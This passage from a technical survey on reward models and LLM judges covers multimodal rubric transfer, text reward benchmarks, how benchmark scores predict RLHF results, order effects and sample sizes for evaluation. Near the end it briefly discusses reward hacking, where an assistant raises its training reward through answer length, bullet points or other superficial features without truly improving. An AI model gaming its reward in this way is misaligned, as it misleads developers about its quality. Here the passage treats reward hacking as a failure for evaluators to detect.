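| Dual RM, GRPO | Text | 71.4 | 72.6 | +1.2 |
| Text-only scorer | Text | 61.2 | 61.0 | −0.2 |
| Omni-RewardModel-R1 | Text and visual, 10,000 pairs | 65.2 | 66.8 | +1.6 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | Text and visual, 317,000 pairs | 61.2 | 71.6 | +10.4 |

The Dual RM paper reports that its judge averaged 74.5% over all six subsets, compared with 69.3% for Omni-RewardModel-R1, which had trained on visual data. But Dual RM's base model scored 72.2% before any training, so it was already ahead. The two judges improved by about the same amount on the visual tasks. This is mildly encouraging for text-only training, although Omni-RewardModel-R1 trained on only 10,000 mixed pairs.

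Training on a large amount of mixed data helped much more. The text-only scorer and Omni-RewardModel-BT started from the same model and used the same format, but only Omni-RewardModel-BT improved on the visual tasks. It also had more than four times as much data, so the visual pairs don't explain the whole difference. Starting from a stronger model can make up for a lack of visual training, since the Dual RM judge finished one point ahead of Omni-RewardModel-BT.

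Specialised models can still be the best choice for a single task. HPSv2, an image scorer, reached 73.7% on image generation, compared with 70.7% for Dual RM's judge. UnifiedReward, a reward model for images and video, reached 79.8% on video generation, compared with 77.4% for Dual RM's judge. But UnifiedReward was right on only 46.9% of the image-editing pairs, so a developer who needs to judge several kinds of output should check a model's accuracy on each kind.

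### Giving one model's rubric to another

Rubrics can also transfer between models. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare text answers about images. Its system, Proxy-GRM, trains a judge to write rubrics that a second model, the proxy, can use to reach the right verdict.

The judge reads the image, the query and both answers, then writes a rubric, an assessment and a verdict. The proxy receives the same material and the rubric, but not the judge's assessment or verdict, and makes its own choice. The judge's reward is

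r = a + p + 0.5 · f.

Here a is 1 if the judge's verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong, p is defined the same way for the proxy's verdict, and f is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted judgement earns 2.5 if both verdicts are right and 0.5 if only one is. A good rubric can therefore make up for a wrong verdict, which RM-NLHF and EnGRICH don't allow. Qiu and colleagues tried seven schemes that made the reward for the judge's verdict depend on the proxy's, and all of them did worse than simple addition.

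With the proxy's reward, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.2% on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs of answers about images, but only from 85.3% to 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. For a third benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the paper gives two different baselines. One table lists 82.9% both with and without the proxy's reward, while another table and part of the text give 80.6% without it. The benchmark has only 170 pairs, so even a rise from 80.6% to 82.9% would mean just four more correct verdicts.

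The judge's accuracy depends on the choice of proxy. The best proxy was a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to follow rubrics by imitating 5,000 examples. Training it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts lowered the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 73.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training lets a model reach correct verdicts through inconsistent reasoning, much as label-only training harmed critiques in text judges. An untrained 3-billion-parameter proxy gave almost no benefit on VL-RewardBench and reduced accuracy on the smallest benchmark to 76.5%.

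Averaging the rewards of several proxies made the judge worse. Even with the best combination, its score on VL-RewardBench fell from 69.5% before reinforcement learning to 62.7% after. Using several proxies is therefore not necessarily safer than using one good proxy.

To test transfer directly, Qiu and colleagues gave the finished judge's rubrics to three other models. The table shows their accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

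| Model using the rubric | Its own rubric (%) | Proxy-GRM's, trained without the proxy (%) | Proxy-GRM's, trained with the proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.9 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.3 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 63.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 |

All three models did much better with a trained judge's rubrics than with their own. Most of the improvement came without the proxy's reward, which added 0.4 to 2.0 points. UnifiedReward-SFT scored 66.1% with no rubric and slightly lower with its own rubrics, which matches the earlier finding that self-written criteria often don't help.

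Some of the improvement may come from rubrics that reveal the judge's choice. The judge writes its rubric after reading both answers, so it could include a criterion such as "mentions the red car" when only its preferred answer mentions one. Another model could then pick that answer without looking at the image. This would count as successful transfer, and the proxy's reward would reinforce it. As with the label filter, testing each rubric on new answers to the same query would help rule this out.

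### A fixed rubric for images

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reduces this risk by settling the rubric before the judge sees any test pairs. The method uses a small number of labelled pairs of images and doesn't change the judge's weights:

1. For each labelled pair, a model that reads images writes five candidate rubrics explaining why people preferred one image.
2. The model filters the rubrics by label, as in OpenRubrics, but can revise a rubric that fails before discarding it.
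3. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one organised rubric for the whole task.
4. The judge uses that rubric for every new pair.

The judge's final rubric is the same for every prompt in a task, although the paper calls its rubrics prompt-specific. The table shows the judges' accuracy without and with this rubric on HPDv3, a set of preferences between generated images, and on the generation and editing parts of MM-RewardBench2.

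| Judge | HPDv3 (%) | Generation (%) | Editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 59.2 → 65.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 79.2 |

The rubric helped in all nine cases, and it helped all three judges on a fourth benchmark. Because it was fixed in advance, it couldn't reveal the answer to a test pair. However, the labelled examples were images, so this isn't transfer from text. The rubric describes what the examples show about people's preferences, and a judge can use it without training.

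The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that judge models have already learned what people prefer and mainly lack a structured way to apply it. On generated images, Qwen3-VL-8B with the rubric scored 7.8 points below GPT-5 without it, and GPT-5 with the rubric scored slightly below Gemini without it. Choosing a stronger judge usually made at least as much difference as adding a rubric.

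Trained scorers again did best on familiar material. HPSv3 scored 76.9% on HPDv3, a benchmark from the same project, ahead of GPT-5 even when GPT-5 used the rubric. It scored only 60.2% on the generation part of MM-RewardBench2.

The same judge can train an image generator. For each prompt, the generator makes two images and the judge picks one using the rubric. Every step that produced the chosen image receives the same positive reward, and every step that produced the other receives a negative one. This training raised FLUX.1-dev's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, from 0.66 to 0.80. The 0.66 is the generator's score before this training, so the gain reflects the extra training as well as the rubric.

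### A cleaner test of transfer

A better experiment would train three copies of one model that can already process images, video and audio. The first would learn from text preference pairs. The second would see the same pairs but be rewarded only for using the correct output format. The third would learn from an equal number of visual pairs. Comparing the first copy with the second would show what the first learned from the text preferences, and comparing it with the third would show how much developers lose by not collecting visual labels.

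Each copy of the judge should judge the test pairs twice, once with criteria written by people and once with criteria it writes itself. If text training helps only with the human criteria, the judge has learned to apply criteria to images but still needs someone to supply them. Researchers should also report results for each task separately and leave text tasks out of the average. If they include ties, they should set the threshold for calling a tie on data outside the test set.

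Evaluators who test a text-trained judge on questions about images should repeat the test with the image hidden, because the judge might improve by choosing the better-written answer without checking it against the image. If the gain from text training is the same with the image hidden, the judge has only become better at judging text.

The test also needs enough pairs to detect a small effect. If training changes whether the judge is right on 15% of n independent pairs, with slightly more corrections than new mistakes, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.15 / n). The five visual tasks in Omni-RewardBench have 2,238 pairs including ties, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Dual RM's gain of 1.2 points is only about 1.5 times the standard error, so it could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to half of that gain would take about 4,200 pairs, and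 more if several of them share the same two images.

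## Where the judgements are accurate, and how to check a pipeline before use

Developers have more ways to test a judge on text than on images or video. But the main text benchmarks measure different things, so a judge can rank high on one and low on another.

### What the text benchmarks measure

RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 queries with two answers each. Its Chat part covers ordinary requests, and Chat Hard covers deliberately tricky ones. Safety includes requests a model should refuse and others it should answer, and Reasoning includes correct and faulty versions of programs.

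*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 queries have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% are unpublished queries from real users, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good scorer should rate all the right answers above any wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

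*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a model detects small differences in content when style might bias its scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduces the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contain 18,593 queries and 113,836 answers. The Preference part records which answers people chose, and the Correctness part has problems with checkable answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

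| Benchmark | Task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 96.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the right answer out of four | 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| RM-Bench | Pick the better content whatever the style | 75.7% for STEP-GRM (8B), 86.2% for o4-mini |
| PPE Preference | Pick the answer people preferred | 60.4% to 69.8% for 20 judges |
| PPE Correctness | Pick a correct answer | 56.6% to 66.7% in DeepSeek's 2025 tests |
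| RMB | Pick the more helpful or harmless answer | 56.5% to 73.8% in DeepSeek's 2025 tests |

The best systems score close to the maximum on RewardBench, so it no longer separates them well. The last four rows come from comparisons that left out Skywork-Reward-V2, so they don't show the best possible scores.

The PPE Preference results come from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where most judges also scored around 90% on RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues left out Ties and split each four-answer item into three pairs, so that score is less close to the ceiling than it sounds. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would get all three right for only 73% of items.

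Accuracy also varies widely between kinds of query, which an average doesn't show. The table compares a scorer with a general-purpose model used as a judge on the original RewardBench 2. The Focus category tests whether a model notices off-topic answers.

| Part | Queries | Skywork-Reward-V2 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
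| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The scorer is very accurate on safety and off-topic answers but gets a third of the precise-instruction queries wrong. That part has only 160 queries, so the scorer's result has a margin of error of about 7 points, and its lead over Gemini there could be chance. The overall average gives those 160 queries the same total weight as the 495 in Focus.

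### A judge and a scorer with the same base model

Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini differ in size, training data and base model, so the table can't show whether scoring or judging is the better method. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek ran a fairer comparison by building a judge and two scorers from Gemma-2-27B, using the same training data wherever the format allowed.

| Benchmark | Judge (%) | Bradley–Terry scorer (%) | Pairwise scorer (%) |
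|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Average | 69.9 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

The main result is that each format has its own strengths. The judge's average is only 1.3 points above the Bradley–Terry scorer's, but the gaps on individual benchmarks range from 3.6 to 11.1 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss these differences.

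The judge's lead on RewardBench disappears against the pairwise scorer, but its lead on RMB is much larger and holds against both scorers. The larger lead may come from how RMB defines a right answer. Malik and colleagues class RMB with benchmarks that measure agreement with people or a judge model rather than verified correctness. A judge could have an advantage if its preferences resemble those of the model that helped label the data. Neither study tests this explanation.

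On problems with checkable answers, the judge is 6.9 points behind a scorer that reads each answer once. With 32 judgements and the meta reward model, the judge reaches 63.2%, which is still 3.5 points behind.

Scorers are not always better at mathematics and programming. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues finds that judges typically beat scorers with the same base model in some reasoning settings, and that a judge's accuracy in mathematics and coding is closely related to how well its base model solves such problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over the scorer in mathematics fits this pattern, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

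For tasks with checkable answers, developers should therefore first run the program or compare the result with a known solution. If they have neither tests nor a solution, they should find out how often the judge's base model solves the tasks itself. If it often fails, a scorer built on the same base model is the safer choice.

### How training data changes the results

A judge's strengths also depend on its training examples. Liang and colleagues say that improving Dual RM on Chat Hard, which favours shorter answers, lowered its accuracy on Chat and Reasoning, although the results given earlier show a loss only on Chat. The paper refers readers to its Section 7 for a detailed analysis, but that section is the conclusion and contains none. Researchers could test whether answer length explains the trade-off by comparing accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with accuracy on pairs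 where it is shorter.

Liang and colleagues trained only on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, which they think limited their RM-Bench results. They recommend balancing several datasets and keeping the training data similar to the queries the judge will receive in use.

Malik and colleagues provide more controlled evidence because they trained many scorers, varying the data and base model. The Skywork data helped most on Focus and Safety, while the Tulu preference mix was better for Factuality. Combining the two gave a higher average score than either alone with every base model. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data, and scorers built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat those built from Llama models ten times their size.

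More varied data may also have helped STEP-GRM, whose developers combined the Skywork data with general, mathematics and programming comparisons. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.2% on the coding part of RM-Bench, compared with 57.5% for Dual RM's GRPO judge. The base models and training methods differ too, so the data may explain only part of the gap.

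### Does a higher benchmark score mean a better assistant?

How well benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance depends on how developers use the model. They predict it well for best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes N answers and the reward model picks one, because this is close to what the benchmarks measure. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to queries in mathematics, programming, factual recall and other areas. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. RM-Bench scores also rise with best-of-N performance in code and mathematics.

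The relationship between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the assistant's performance is weaker when the reward model is used to train the assistant. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with PPO. The assistant averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training, and most reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised its average to about 60.

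Some reward models with high scores did much worse when they were built from a different base model than the assistant or had trained on different kinds of queries. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model and data instead of downloading the finished model.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. The measured reward rose in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed.

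The two judges differed much more in their reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave reasons that didn't match a reference explanation for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. If a judge picks the right answer because it has bullet points, an assistant trained on those verdicts may learn to write bullet points.

Across the judges they tested, Lai and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 between verdict accuracy and the trained assistant's average score. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted only if its reasons were also right. Much of this difference seems to depend on one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the paper's individual results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts the score better, but verdict accuracy is more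 useful than the overall correlations suggest. The stricter measure may also favour judges that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges' reasons against them.

Other studies support a weak link between accuracy and training results:

- In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.
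- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores broadly tracked reward model quality, but a higher score didn't always give a better assistant. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward through longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences. Their rankings of reward models had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 with rankings by results in use. The exact values are consistent with a comparison of just six reward models, so they could change a great deal with a larger set.

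*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers one explanation. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some mistakes do no harm in training and a few help. For example, a reward model that ranks two terrible answers in the wrong order will do little damage if the assistant almost never writes either of them. Accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each mistake usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

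A low score in one area may also matter more than a good average, because training can exploit the weak area. Gehrmann notes that the PPE paper found pessimistic measures of performance more informative than averages.

### Order, repetition and human disagreement

A benchmark score can hide an order effect, where a judge's verdict depends on which answer it reads first. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time when the better answer comes first and 66% when it comes second. It will average 75% on a benchmark that shuffles the answers, but it can be right in both orders on at most 66% of pairs.

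Gehrmann lists answer order among the factors that can distort a judge's results, but doesn't measure how large the effect is. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the answers so that the effect averages out over many votes, but it's still present in each judgement. Developers who rely on a single judgement per pair therefore need to measure the effect for their own judge.

Two judges can be equally accurate but differ in repeatability. If a judge has a 75% chance of being right on every pair, two independent runs will disagree on 37.5% of pairs on average. Another judge could always be right on the same 75% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, so its verdicts would never change. Voting across repeated runs could improve the first judge's accuracy but not the second's.

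Human labels limit what a benchmark can measure. Gehrmann used SEAHORSE, a dataset in which people marked whether an article supported its summary. Two people agreed 73% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the language models tested matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

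We can estimate how much this disagreement limits a judge's score. If each annotator independently gives the right label with probability q, two annotators agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.73 gives a q of about 0.84. Even a perfect judge would score only about 84% against one annotator's labels. A majority of three such annotators would be right 93% of the time, so it is worth collecting three labels per pair. The calculation assumes that each pair has a right answer. When annotators disagree because they want different things, more labels give a better estimate of how opinion is divided but can't show which answer is correct.

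### Deciding how many labels to collect

No public benchmark can replace a test on the intended use. Developers should draw a random sample of real queries, have the assistant they plan to train write two answers to each, and ask three people to independently choose the better answer. They should set these pairs aside before anyone adjusts the prompts or rubrics.

To compare two systems, such as a judge with and without a rubric, both should judge the same pairs. Pairs where both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. The number of pairs needed is roughly

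n = 7.85 · d / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and d is the share of pairs on which exactly one system is right. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 3 points, δ is 0.03.

| Share of pairs on which exactly one system is right (%) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 870 |
| 15 | 1,310 |
| 20 | 1,740 |
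| 30 | 2,620 |

A pilot with 200 pairs gives a first estimate of d. If d is 15%, the full test needs 1,310 pairs and 3,930 labels. Testing the two systems on separate sets would take about 3,100 pairs for each system, assuming accuracies of 75% and 78%. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on one system's accuracy of 75% is about 8 points, which is enough to identify a very inaccurate system but not to show which of two reasonable systems is better.

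### What to check, and what a failure implies

Developers should measure how often annotators agree before testing any model. If two people agree on only 60% of pairs, the instructions may be unclear or the users may want different things. Clearer instructions can fix the first problem. If the disagreement remains, a single reward will favour some users over others, and small differences in accuracy mean little.

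To check whether the order of the responses affects the verdicts, developers should have the judge assess every pair in both orders and assess a sample twice in the same order. If 14% of verdicts change after a swap and 9% change on a repeat, randomness explains most of the changes and order accounts for roughly 5 percentage points. If many verdicts change on a repeat, developers should collect several judgements per pair. If order has a large additional effect, they should judge both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as ties.

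**Baselines.** The full pipeline should compete with a scorer alone, the same judge without a rubric, and the judge with a rubric from an unrelated query. The judge should take the same number of samples in each version. Suppose 1,310 pairs give these results:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 75 |
| Scorer alone | 77 |
| Judge with an unrelated rubric | 78 |
| Full pipeline | 79 |

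If exactly one of the two systems is right on 15% of pairs, the standard error of each difference is about 1.1 points. The pipeline clearly beats the judge without a rubric, but an unrelated rubric gives almost the same benefit. The gain probably comes from making the judge write more before it decides, and a simpler prompt might do as well. An unrelated rubric can also mislead a judge, so a pipeline that beats it may still be no better than the judge without a rubric.

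The pipeline's 2-point lead over the scorer is less than twice the standard error. With a result like this, developers who need only a number should use the scorer, which takes far less computation. If they need written reasons, they can keep the judge, but they shouldn't claim it is more accurate.

**Results by domain.** If the 1,310 pairs divide equally among four kinds of query, each kind has about 330 pairs, which is enough to detect a 6-point gap but not a 3-point one. A pipeline that fails in one domain may still be useful in others. Developers can send queries from the failing domain to a scorer or a program, or collect more training data for that domain. They should be especially careful with safety, where RubricBench found the largest gap between human and model-written rubrics.

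To check a judge's reasons, someone who knows the subject should read about 200 critiques with correct verdicts and mark those whose main reason is wrong. If 40% of the main reasons are wrong, the margin of error is about 7 points, small enough to distinguish this judge from one with a rate of 59%. A judge with a high rate of wrong reasons may still be usable for choosing among finished answers, but developers shouldn't train an assistant with it until they have improved its critiques.

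Before a long training run, developers should do a short one and compare the assistant it produces with the starting version on new queries. A judge from another model family should choose between their answers without seeing the rubric, and people should check a sample of its choices. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 785 comparisons, and distinguishing 53% from 50% takes about 2,180.

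If the training reward rises but the independent win rate doesn't, the likely cause is reward hacking, which can occur even in a pipeline that passed every earlier check. Developers should then look for the mismatches that Malik and colleagues found, and try a reward model built from the assistant's own base model and trained on similar queries.
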